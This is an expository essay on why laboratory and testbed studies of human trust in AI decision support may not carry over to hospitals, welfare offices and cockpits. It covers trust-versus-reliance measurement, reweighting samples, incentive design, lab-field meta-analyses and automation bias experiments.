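# Why laboratory experiments and testbeds may not generalise to operational AI decision support

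## What a trust experiment measures

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, an alert, a recommendation or a plan and leaves the decision to them. For example, a program outlines a suspicious patch on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the patient. A risk score appears beside a benefit claim, and a caseworker decides whether to investigate. A planning tool suggests a course of action to a military staff, and the commander accepts, changes or rejects it.

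Researchers have studied how people treat such advice since the 1980s, mostly in testbeds, which are constructed environments where people and systems work on made-up problems. A testbed can be anything from a quiz on a web page to a full-scale exercise. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 46 user studies in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, and all but three were controlled experiments. The decisions that matter happen in hospitals, welfare offices and headquarters, and to judge whether the results apply there, we first need to know what the experiments measure.

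### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish between trusting a system and using it. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them when something is at risk and the outcome is uncertain. This wording follows John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition, the most common one in the 83 papers that Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux reviewed in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2021). Their review breaks trust into three elements: the person is vulnerable (has something to lose), the person expects things to go well, and trust is an attitude, which behaviour alone doesn't reliably reveal. In their example, a patient may trust a doctor but decline the proposed treatment because it costs too much, or have little faith in the treatment but take it because there is no alternative.

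Reliance is what a person does with the advice, and an observer can count it. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Papers are hard to compare because they use different terms. Vereschak and colleagues, for example, call following advice "compliance" and use "reliance" for asking for it. Calibration is how well a person's trust or reliance matches the quality of the system. Someone who relies heavily on an excellent system is well calibrated, and so is someone who ignores a useless one.

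Experiments usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a log of decisions, and the two can differ widely. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discuss five of them by text chat with an "advisor". The advisor was GPT-4.5, a large language model, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. For one group of 37 students, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. At the end, they rated their likelihood of following this advisor in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Yet in the fifth conversation, minutes earlier, 61% of them had switched from their own answer to the advisor's.

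Taken separately, the questionnaire suggests that these students had dismissed the advisor, and the log suggests that most of them believed it.

The 61% may include students who would have switched without an advisor, because the researchers chose a fifth question on which each student felt unsure. They assumed that a student with confidence *c* in the first answer would switch by chance (1 − *c*)/2 of the time. Average confidence on these questions was 21%, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. On the earlier questions, where students felt much surer, the bad advisor's success in changing minds fell from 56% to 35% as its errors accumulated. The trust ratings ranked the three groups in the same order as their reliance. An advisor with four right answers scored 4.1 and persuaded 95% of students; one with two right and two wrong scored 3.9 and persuaded 80%. But nobody could have worked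 out the level of reliance from the ratings, and that level is usually what matters for safety.

Researchers saw decades ago that trust and reliance can differ. Mehrotra and colleagues recount a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system made people think it more reliable but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. Newer results are mixed. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people with higher trust followed the advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for only 18% of the variation in agreement, and the correlations within the separate explanation groups were, oddly, negative. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that only one of several dimensions of trust, belief in the system's competence, predicted reliance, and only weakly. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We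 Know?* (2026) complained of AI's invented facts and shallow reasoning but still relied on it heavily.

### The standard experiment

In a typical session, a case appears on the screen, such as the file of a past loan applicant whose repayment record the researchers already have. The participant first judges whether the applicant will repay, and may also state how confident they are. Then the AI's advice appears, sometimes with an explanation, and the participant keeps or changes their answer. The computer scores this final decision against the known outcome, and the next case appears. Participants fill in a trust questionnaire at the end of the session or after each block of cases.

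Among the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, 46 showed the AI's advice straight away, 14 asked for a judgement first, and a handful let participants decide whether to request advice. Studies that set out to measure over- and under-reliance now usually ask for a judgement first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-stage format in 20 of 22. Without a first judgement, researchers can't tell whether a participant who agrees with the AI was influenced by it or would have given the same answer anyway. But the two-stage format is less like real work, where few people receive a recommendation only after they have made up their minds. All seven studies of functioning prototypes in Vereschak and colleagues' review showed the advice immediately.

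The designer also chooses what feedback participants get, and this choice can decide the result. Most experiments reveal the right answer immediately. When Jones and colleagues withheld it, participants could no longer tell advisors apart. The consistently wrong advisor persuaded them 48% of the time, and the consistently right one 38%.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The participant follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

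| | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Participant follows the AI | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Participant rejects the AI | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Final answer correct | 76 | 8 | 84 |

Acceptance is the share of all advice that the participant follows, which here is (76 + 12)/100, or 88%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the participant follows, 12/20 or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right advice that the participant rejects, 4/80 or 5%. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, so the final decisions are correct in 76 + 8 = 84 cases. This 84% accuracy would change if the mix of right and wrong advice changed, even if the participant still followed right and wrong advice at the same rates.

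Acceptance alone gives very little information about how well a participant judges advice. A second participant who also followed 88% of the advice, but chose which pieces at random, would accept 88% of the 80 right answers (70.4) and reject 12% of the 20 wrong ones (2.4), for a final accuracy of about 73%. The first participant scored 11 points higher because they could to some degree tell good advice from bad. A third participant who accepted everything would score 80%, the same as the AI alone, so the first participant improved on the AI by four points despite accepting more than half of its errors.

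Suppose the participant also judged each case before seeing the AI's advice, and was right in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI was right and 12 of the 20 where it was wrong, for an unaided accuracy of 72%. In the other 20 cases where the AI was right, the participant started out wrong and corrected 16 answers after seeing the advice. In the 12 cases where the participant started out right and the AI was wrong, the participant kept the right answer in 8 and gave it up in 4. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures based on these disagreements, both introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. Here, relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 8/12, or 67%.

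The 60% over-reliance figure counts 12 errors that the participant "followed", but the AI caused only four of them. The participant had already made the other eight before the AI gave the same wrong answers. Without first judgements, an experiment could not distinguish these two kinds of error. Many older experiments recorded even less. Vereschak and colleagues found only four papers that separated following right advice from following wrong advice.

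### Kinds of controlled study

The cheapest kind is the online experiment, in which paid volunteers, often from a crowd-work site, judge short cases in a browser. The crowd-sourced studies in the 2021 review averaged 340 participants, compared with 51 for the rest, but few of those volunteers do the job in question for a living.

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a prepared set of past images for which the correct diagnosis is known, for instance from a later biopsy. Each clinician often reads the set both with and without the AI, some weeks apart so that their memory of the images fades. The readers are professionals and the images come from real patients, but nobody's treatment depends on the reading.

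A simplified simulation keeps one central decision from a job and leaves out the rest. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a pothole inspection study in which participants chose how many images to delegate to an automated inspector, while the researchers varied the inspector's reliability. Driving and military reconnaissance are common subjects for these simulations.

A full simulator reproduces a workstation, such as a cockpit or control room with working instruments, and trained crews deal with scripted faults under time pressure. An exercise involves a whole team or organisation, sometimes for days, in an invented scenario with people playing the opponent. It may be run only once, and experts have to judge whether most of the decisions were good because there is no answer key for them.

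As studies move from browser experiments to exercises, they generally resemble the job more, but they have fewer repetitions and are harder to score. The pattern isn't strict, since reader studies have both real experts and known answers, which is a large part of their appeal in medicine.

### What control buys

One advantage of testing trust with quizzes for undergraduates is that the researcher knows the right answer. On a hospital ward, the right answer may not be known for months, if ever, and if a doctor overrides a warning and changes the treatment, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

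Random assignment is at least as valuable. In a workplace, enthusiasts tend to pick up a new tool first, so comparing users with non-users partly means comparing two kinds of people. When participants are assigned a version at random, the groups differ in this way only by chance.

An experimenter can also give every participant the same wrong recommendation, as often as the design requires. The advisor in the experiment by Jones and colleagues failed four times in a row, which a system good enough to deploy might take a very long time to do. Mehrotra and colleagues cite Miller's argument that researchers can't establish that a new display or training has calibrated anyone's trust unless they vary how trustworthy the machine is. This makes such manipulation close to indispensable. The errors also harm no one in the laboratory. The students received a debriefing and a list of correct answers,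 but researchers could not deliberately expose patients to wrong recommendations in the same way.

### What the reviews found

The definition of trust includes vulnerability. Participants in a harmless experiment have nothing to lose, so they aren't vulnerable, and this element of trust is missing.

Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers published up to the start of 2021 and worried that some had measured confidence or reliance and labelled it trust. Only 22 of the papers defined trust. Twelve studies put nothing at stake. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 attached real consequences to a decision, usually money but sometimes a tedious wait, and 48 used pretend ones such as game points or a virtual car crash. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7. Thirty-two papers used a total of 21 different multi-question scales to measure trust.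 More than half of those papers altered the scale they used, and none checked that the altered version still worked.

That worry weakens some claims more than others. A count of accepted recommendations still accurately records what the participants did, whatever they felt. It is less safe to infer an attitude from that count, and then to attribute the attitude to people who do have something to lose.

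Later reviews show little sign of improvement. Mehrotra and colleagues, covering 2012 to mid-2022, found some element of risk in 78.3% of user studies, but mostly in the form of points. Performance-related pay appeared in 21.7%, and one study involved physical danger (dismantling vehicle batteries for recycling). Where nothing was at stake, they found it hard to argue that participants had shown trust at all. The 2021 review found monetary stakes in 18.5% of quantitative studies, but the two reviews cover overlapping years, so the small difference is not evidence of a trend. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies with crowd workers. In that review, 47 papers reported a bonus on top of base pay, and about 40 mentioned only base pay.

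Reviews differ on how often trust studies measure behaviour. About 40% of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues examined used self-report, 26% used behaviour and 20% used both. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in humanlike agents, 46 studies relied on self-report alone and seven observed what people did. All 22 studies in the 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis measured behaviour against correct answers, but Raees and Papangelis had selected papers that did this, so their count can't show how common the practice has become.

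All of this concerns research settings. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) conceded in *On the Way to Improving Experimental Protocols to Evaluate Users’ Trust* that researchers knew little about how organisations evaluate trust in the systems they already use.

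## Stating the claim that is to carry over

An organisation that hopes a laboratory result will hold in its own offices must first write down what it expects to happen there. The claim "AI advice improves decisions" is too vague to disprove, because it doesn't specify whose decisions, which AI, or what counts as an improvement.

### The parts of a claim

The usual scheme for filling these gaps comes from the methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. In their 2002 textbook, external validity is the question of whether a causal relationship still holds when the persons, treatments, outcomes and settings change. The treatment is whatever the experimenter gives to one group and not to another, which in this field usually means a system's advice displayed in a particular way. For decision support it helps to list the task separately, since the same program may help with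 easy cases and get in the way on hard ones. A finding then fits a sentence like this:

> For [people] doing [task] in [setting], [this version of the system, shown this way] changed [outcome] by [amount, with its margin of error], compared with [the alternative].

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains a similar sentence for reviewers to fill in, and warns that a finding that doesn't fit the sentence is probably overstated.

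The comparison is easy to leave out, and it can change what a number means. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61% of students followed the discredited advisor. That is high compared with the roughly 40% who might have switched anyway, but low compared with the 95% who followed the reliable advisor. Someone worried about over-reliance would quote the first comparison, and someone arguing that people learn from a system's mistakes would quote the second.

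Suppose a welfare office takes the second claim, that people follow an AI less after seeing it fail, and wants to apply it to a program that scores benefit claims for risk of fraud. The two versions look like this:

| Part of the claim | In the experiment | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Psychology students | Caseworkers who decide on claims every day |
| Task | A two-choice question on which the student felt unsure | Whether to investigate a claimant, with a file to read |
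| System | GPT-4.5, arguing by text chat for an assigned answer | A number beside the claim |
| Comparison | Four wrong answers in a row against four right ones | A month with many bad scores against a month with few |
| Outcome | Switching to the advisor's answer | Investigations of people who did nothing wrong |
| Setting | One session, with the correct answer shown after each chat | Months of work, in which many errors never come to light |

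The columns differ in every row, but a difference matters only if the feature is an effect modifier, meaning it changes the size or direction of the effect. The students and the caseworkers probably differ in musical taste, for example, but that is unlikely to change the effect. The difference in the last row looks much more serious, because people can't lose faith in a system over errors they never discover.

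Surface realism is also a poor guide to which rows of the table matter. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, argued that generalisation depends more on the meaning participants give to the situation and their own actions than on how closely the laboratory resembles ordinary life. Even a perfect replica of a control room gives little evidence about vigilance if the crew treat the session as a game. They also insisted that whether a result generalises is an empirical question, so we can use the table only to decide which rows to investigate.

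The claim also needs a date. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that findings lose validity over time when their subject changes quickly. He was writing about social science in the internet age, but a finding about "AI advice" that doesn't name the model and the year has the same weakness.

### Sign and size

Sometimes an organisation needs only part of a claim to carry over. Egami and Hartman, who work on methods for political science, distinguish between generalising the sign of an effect (whether the treatment helps or harms) and generalising its size. A hospital choosing between two displays of the same risk score only needs to know which one leads to fewer mistakes. A hospital that plans to have one radiologist do the work of two with the help of AI needs to know how much the AI helps.

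Claiming that the sign of an effect will carry over takes weaker assumptions than claiming that its size will. Researchers can repeat the experiment with different people, tasks and outcomes and check whether the direction stays the same. Suppose advice raises accuracy by 10 points among students, 6 among trainee caseworkers and 1 among experienced ones. If the effect in the welfare office lies within this range, it must be positive, though it could be 2 points or 9. But the effect may fall outside the range. For example, advice might lower accuracy in an office where managers punish anyone who departs from the score.

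### Reweighting by group

The size of an effect is harder to carry over, but one common distortion has a simple correction. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined experiment in which programmers look for defects in code with and without generative AI. Beginners may benefit more, because experts would have spotted most of what the AI suggests. Beginners are also cheaper and easier to recruit, so the experiment has too many of them and overestimates the average benefit.

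The correction is to work out the effect in each group separately and then average the groups in the proportions found in operation:

*effect in operation = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share in operation)*

Suppose that advice adds 10 points of accuracy for novices and 1 point for experts.

| | Gain from advice | Share of the sample | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
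| Novices | 10 points | 80% | 10% |
| Experts | 1 point | 20% | 90% |
| Average gain | | 8.2 points | 1.9 points |

The experiment's result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 points. The workforce can expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points, less than a quarter of that. The experiment was run correctly, and 8.2 is correct for a workforce made up mostly of novices.

The average effect can even have the opposite sign in the workforce. If the advice distracts experts and lowers their performance by 2 points, the sample still gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points, while the workforce loses 0.8.

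The shares should normally be shares of decisions, which can differ from shares of staff. If novices are 10% of the workforce but work the busy night shift and make 30% of the decisions, the average gain in the original example is 3.7 points per decision instead of 1.9.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 80 novices and 20 experts, the experts carry nine tenths of the weight in the corrected estimate. If individual results vary equally in both groups, that estimate is only about as precise as one from 25 people drawn from the real workforce. Adding 100 more novices leaves the equivalent number at about 25, while adding 20 more experts raises it to 49. Frattini and colleagues don't give this calculation, but they also advise researchers who already have plenty of students to put their remaining effort into recruiting a few senior engineers.

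They also tested the correction on 1,000 simulated programmers, about 175 of whom were selected for an experiment that favoured the inexperienced. The true average benefit of AI was set at 16.7 on an arbitrary scale. Over 50 runs, a plain comparison of the AI and no-AI groups greatly overestimated the benefit. A regression in which the benefit fell in a straight line with experience was closer but still too high, because the simulated fall was curved. Two methods that used the experience of the whole population gave estimates centred roughly on the true average. One reweighted individual participants, as above, and its estimates varied widely between runs. The other predicted each person's result with and without AI from their experience and averaged the differences, and its estimates varied much less.

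The makers of the simulation knew that experience was the only modifier. In a real workforce, the correction works only if two conditions hold. Every group in operation must appear in the sample, because weighting can't make up for a group with no members. The effect within each group must also be the same inside and outside the experiment. An unmeasured modifier breaks this second condition. If the experts who volunteer are the ones who enjoy new software, they differ from the experts in the workforce as a whole, and the 1-point gain is the gain for enthusiasts. Years of service may also be a poor measure of expertise; as Frattini and colleagues note, an engineer with twice the years isn't necessarily twice as experienced.

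### Features that never varied

Now suppose the modifier is whether a mistake has real consequences. In the laboratory no one could lose a job or harm a patient, so 100% of the sample had nothing at stake. The formula requires the effect of advice on people with something at stake, which the experiment did not measure. Increasing the sample to 10,000 participants would only make the estimate for people with nothing at stake more precise.

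*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. It separates features that vary between individuals within a study, such as age, from features that are fixed for everyone at a site, such as local economic conditions. Each site provides one observation of the fixed features, however many people took part. *S* sites therefore give *S* − 1 independent comparisons, and if more than *S* − 1 site features could matter, the data can't separate their effects. The paper's main example uses experiments in six countries to try to predict the effect of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina. The six sites give at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine site-level terms, so at least four combinations of those terms remain undetermined.

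A typical trust experiment takes place at one site. It therefore gives no comparisons at all.

Results from a second site help with some predictions but not others. Suppose, in a version of their two-site example, that advice adds 8 points of accuracy in a laboratory with no time pressure or real consequences, and 2 points in a field trial at a hospital with both. Together the two features remove 6 points. For another hospital with the same pressure and consequences, 2 points is a reasonable prediction. But a welfare office may have real consequences and little time pressure. Advice would add 2 points there if the consequences account for the whole loss, but 8 if time pressure does. Both explanations fit the data equally well, as do others in which one feature increases the benefit and the other reduces it by more than 6 points.

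Boyarsky and colleagues then ask the analyst to state an assumption and calculate the range of effects that remain possible. In the example, the analyst might assume that the two features act separately, so that their effects add up, and that neither can change the gain by more than 5 points. Consequences must then account for a loss of between 1 and 5 points, because time pressure can't explain more than 5 of the missing 6. The predicted gain in the welfare office is therefore between 3 and 7 points. They recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range, which lets a sceptical reader see which one to dispute. I chose the 5-point limit arbitrarily for this example, but in their method the limits also come from the analyst.

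An experimenter can sometimes avoid the difficulty by varying a feature that would otherwise be the same for all participants, for instance by paying half of them for accuracy. That would measure the effect of a bonus, which is still quite different from the effect of the risk of a lawsuit.

### Claims about what can happen

Not every experiment is supposed to predict an operational setting, and the psychologist Douglas Mook thought that critics of artificial experiments often missed this. The argument of Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) runs roughly as follows:

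1. An artificial setting or an odd sample weakens a conclusion if that conclusion is about other settings or other people.
2. Many experiments draw no conclusion of that kind. They test a theory, by checking whether something happens in the laboratory that ought to happen there if the theory is true.
3. Other experiments only set out to show that something can occur, and for this a single artificial case is enough, even if the thing is rare in ordinary life.
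4. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss such experiments because their samples or settings are unrepresentative.

One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Given a choice between a wire "mother" that gave milk and a cloth one that didn't, the monkeys clung to the cloth one. Orphaned laboratory monkeys represent hardly any population of interest, but a theory then in favour, that infants become attached to whatever feeds them, should have applied to these infants too. Mook added that artificiality can sometimes strengthen a generalisation, because if an effect appears even where conditions leave little room for it, we have more reason to expect it elsewhere. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983) defended a similar position for consumer research in *Beyond External Validity*, considering external validity relatively less important when the aim is to test a theory.

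This defence covers much of the research on AI advice. The experiment by Jones and colleagues refutes the belief that people will stop following an AI once they have watched it fail repeatedly, if that belief is meant as a general law, even though the participants were students. Experiments can also legitimately show that a confident tone *can* raise reliance on wrong advice, or test a theory that explanations help by prompting people to check. If explanations don't prompt checking even when participants have plenty of time and nothing else to do, that counts against the theory.

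It does not cover rates, because the 61% is specific to one group of students and one set of questions. Knowing that people can follow a discredited advisor doesn't let us estimate how many nurses would. It also doesn't cover recommendations to buy or redesign a system, because these predict an improvement in a particular setting. Nor does it support claims that a system is safe. A clean result from a testbed is weaker evidence of safety than a bad result is of danger, because one case of over-reliance proves that it can happen, while a session without any doesn't rule it out.

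A problem arises when a paper tests a theory and then gives advice to hospitals. The experiment may be a faultless test of the theory, but the advice is a prediction about hospitals and needs all the parts of the claim set out above. Mook himself accepted that research findings ultimately matter because they help us understand everyday life. Gregory Mitchell, a law professor at the University of Virginia, quotes this remark in a paper on how well laboratory findings predict what happens outside the laboratory.

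### How laboratory effects have fared in the field

For *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, Mitchell (2012) collected 82 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. They contained 217 pairs of effects, each with one from the laboratory (or the less realistic condition) and one from the field (or the more realistic condition). He was repeating a 1999 comparison by Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, who had found a correlation of 0.73 between laboratory and field effects across 38 pairs and concluded that psychological laboratories were doing well.

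After setting aside one extreme pair, Mitchell found almost the same overall correlation, 0.71 (0.64 with that pair included). Effects that were large in the laboratory tended to be large in the field. But the correlation varied widely between subfields. It was 0.89 across 72 pairs in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and 0.53 across 80 pairs in social psychology. Without the workplace studies, the overall correlation dropped to 0.55.

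A correlation can be high even if every field effect is half the size of its laboratory counterpart, so Mitchell also compared the effects' signs and sizes. In 30 of 215 pairs (14%), the effect pointed in opposite directions in the laboratory and the field. Social psychology had 21 of these reversals, which was over a quarter of its pairs, and workplace psychology had two. Laboratory and field effects were nearly equal in size on average, but the differences between paired effects had a standard deviation of 0.18. The average effect was 0.17 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, so a typical gap between laboratory and field was about as large as a typical effect.

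*Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compared 203 pairs from workplace research alone and found an average effect of 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. Effects may therefore shrink by more than two fifths even in the area where Mitchell found the best agreement. His own average difference was near zero, which doesn't suggest a general shrinkage, and neither comparison gives a standard reduction to apply to a new result.

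It isn't obvious which subfield research on AI advice most resembles. It studies people at work, but its participants are often students or crowd workers in short sessions, much as in social psychology. Within workplace psychology, the topic closest to advised judgement may be the evaluation of employees, where the correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.97 for organisational behaviour. Mitchell's pairs also cover only questions that researchers had studied often enough, both inside and outside the laboratory, to pool the results. Many questions about AI advice have never had a field study.

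The size of the laboratory effect may be a better guide than the subfield to whether a result carries over. Among small effects (0.20 or less), 22.7% changed sign in the field, compared with 6.1% of medium effects and 2.6% of those above 0.40. An organisation that chooses a display because it did slightly better in a testbed is therefore relying on the kind of result that reversed most often.

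## Checking the participants and what they had at stake

Reweighting a sample towards experts is only possible if the sample includes some, and most experiments on AI advice include none. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 reliance studies they reviewed, published between 2020 and 2025, used crowd workers or other lay people. The samples were large, averaging 309 participants, but in 45% of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half the studies (11) listed their lay samples or unfamiliar tasks as limitations.

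Although 20 studies used lay people, fewer than half had a mismatch, because many of the tasks need no training. Anyone can plan a trip or judge a film review, so crowd workers are suitable participants for studies of those tasks. But three of the review's four studies of medical diagnosis, drug prescription or criminal reoffending also used crowd workers.

In 2021, Lai, Chen and colleagues surveyed more than 80 papers for *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* and found that experts already seldom took part, even though many of the tasks called for expertise. They suggest that researchers often choose a task because a public dataset exists. For example, many experiments ask people to predict reoffending because records of American defendants are easy to download. Crowd workers are also much easier to recruit than judges.

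### Comparing the sample with the users

Expertise matters partly because it changes how much reliance is sensible. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. A lay participant who is right 55% of the time alone would do better by accepting all its advice, while a specialist who is right 90% of the time would do worse. If lay participants follow 85% of the advice and specialists follow 60%, the difference doesn't show that the lay participants are gullible. Lai and colleagues point out that people may rely more on AI when a task is hard for them, and that a finding from such a task may not hold where people outperform the AI.

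A study should also report how well participants know both the job and the tool, because they may know one without the other. A radiologist may have read mammograms for 20 years without ever using software that marks them, while a computer science student may understand the software but know nothing about mammograms.

Practice with the tool is especially hard to reproduce in a short session. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child abuse hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. They had a three-hour training session before the score was introduced. Over the next three years, the 11 most experienced screeners handled 11,680 reports, or about 1,060 each. A participant who sees 20 scores in an afternoon gets only as much practice as these workers had within their first weeks.

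The groups also differ in how they were selected. An employer chose the screeners, and those who disliked the work or did it badly may have left. Crowd workers choose a task from a list, often because of the pay. Even a study of real professionals has to rely on volunteers, who may not be typical of their colleagues.

### How payment affects the use of advice

Researchers often offer a bonus to make participants care about their answers. Kaur and colleagues found that 36 of the 97 crowd-work papers in their review used incentives for a stated purpose, most often to make the experiment more like real life. Bonuses may depend on performance, on finishing an optional part of the study, or on luck, for example when the researcher picks one answer at random and pays if it is correct.

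These payment rules give participants different incentives to check the AI. Suppose again that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that a participant who checks every case would get 90 right. The table applies payment rules from the reviewed papers to this imaginary task.

| Payment rule | Extra pay for checking all 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Flat fee | Nothing |
| 5 cents for each right answer | 10 × 5 = 50 cents |
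| 5 cents for each right answer, minus 2 cents for each wrong one | 10 × 7 = 70 cents |
| $1 if one randomly chosen answer is right | 10% of $1 = 10 cents on average |
| $5 for getting more than 65% right | Nothing |

If checking takes 30 seconds per case, the participant spends an extra 50 minutes. At $12 an hour, the rate participants earned in one of the papers, this time is worth $10. The largest bonus, $5, covers only half of that, and a participant who accepts every recommendation scores 80% and receives it anyway.

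A participant who cares only about money should therefore accept everything the AI suggests. An experimenter might attribute this to blind faith in AI, when the participant may have worked out that accepting everything pays best. Many people check anyway because they are curious or want to do well. But the calculation shows why readers learn little from a report of "performance-based pay" unless it also gives the payment rule and the amounts.

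The evidence on whether larger stakes change behaviour is mixed. Kaur and colleagues describe one experiment in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust in a model, at least over the small range tested. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first concerns behaviour and the second an attitude, and the tasks also differed. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected their results.

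Researchers could pay participants extra for right answers when the AI is wrong. This would encourage checking, but it would also reward the behaviour they are trying to measure. Kaur and colleagues considered this for a trip-planning study and decided against it because they wanted to know how people would use the advice without such encouragement.

What participants believe about the payment also matters. In one reviewed study, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus for thoroughness, then paid it to everyone. The participants worked under the rule they had been told, so that is the relevant rule for interpreting their behaviour. Only five papers discussed how the researchers had communicated the incentives.

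### What a bonus leaves out

Bonuses for correct answers are usually small. The trip-planning study paid £8 an hour plus 20p for each correct answer. Participants earned £8.44 an hour on average, so the bonus made up about 5% of their pay. A professional who makes a serious mistake may face a disciplinary hearing or a lawsuit, or lose their career.

A larger bonus would not solve the problem, because accuracy pay usually treats all errors as equally bad. On a child abuse hotline, missing a child in danger is much worse than investigating a family that turns out to be safe. Let *M* be the cost of a missed case, *F* the cost of a needless investigation, and *p* the probability that the child is in danger. Investigating is the better choice when

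*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, or equivalently *p > F / (F + M)*.

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold for investigating is 50%. If a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Given a report with a 30% chance of danger, a participant paid for accuracy should therefore close the case, while a screener should investigate it. They would use the same score differently even if they understood it equally well. An experimenter could fix this particular problem by charging participants nine times as much for a missed case as for an unnecessary investigation.

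Liability is harder to imitate. A bonus for accuracy pays the same for a correct answer however the participant reached it, but liability can depend on how someone made a decision as well as on whether it was right. A nurse who overrides a correct warning may have to explain the decision alone, while one who follows a wrong warning can point to the system, so nurses have a reason to follow the advice. But where a court or employer holds nurses responsible for every decision, following a bad recommendation is no defence, and nurses have more reason to check the advice. Without knowing the rules of the workplace, we can't say whether liability will raise or lower reliance.

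Workplaces may also make it harder to disagree with the system. In the hotline study, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a case only if its score for the risk of the child's removal from home was 18 or more out of 20. An experiment with "accept" and "reject" buttons of equal size leaves out this extra step.

Finally, in operational work the person harmed by a mistake is often not the person who made it. In an experiment, a participant who wrongly closes an invented case loses 20p, and no child is harmed. Some professionals may respond to the possibility of real harm by checking more carefully, and others by leaving the decision to the machine so that they feel less responsible. Money can give participants something to lose, which is enough for a weak version of the vulnerability in the definition of trust, but it can't make them responsible for another person.

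### Having to justify a decision

Accountability, or expecting to explain one's decisions to somebody, is easier to create in a laboratory. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it on students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction even though better evidence contradicts it.

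The students did a simplified flight task in which they kept a marker on target while watching a set of gauges. An automated aid alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or signalled one that had not happened. The gauges were always reliable, so a student who looked at them could catch every error.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), showed how strong the bias could be. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its false instructions.

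In the 2000 experiment, the researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for a different part of the task or for nothing. The students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds than the others. Holding people accountable for the wrong thing may therefore bring no benefit. For instance, a manager who asks caseworkers to justify only how many files they close shouldn't expect the improvement seen in this experiment.

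The researchers also wanted to know whether accountability worked on people other than students. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already tried it in two different samples in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, then reported an experiment with 25 professional airline pilots who were used to cockpits with computer displays. The pilots flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference.

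There are at least two explanations. Their job may already make pilots feel answerable for a flight, so a warning from an experimenter adds little. The experiment also split only 25 pilots between conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors. But this comparison was made afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

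The student result shows that accountability can reduce errors among people who otherwise have little reason to worry about them. Someone planning to introduce it in a real control room still wouldn't know how much further errors would fall among staff who could already lose their licences.

### Whether experts do better

The same pilots' results also give reason to doubt that expertise protects people from bad advice. They missed about 55% of the automation failures they had a chance to catch. In another part of the flight, a message on the display falsely reported an engine fire. The engine readings were normal and there were no other signs of a fire, yet every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. In a questionnaire, the pilots said such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Many also remembered seeing supporting signs that had never appeared.

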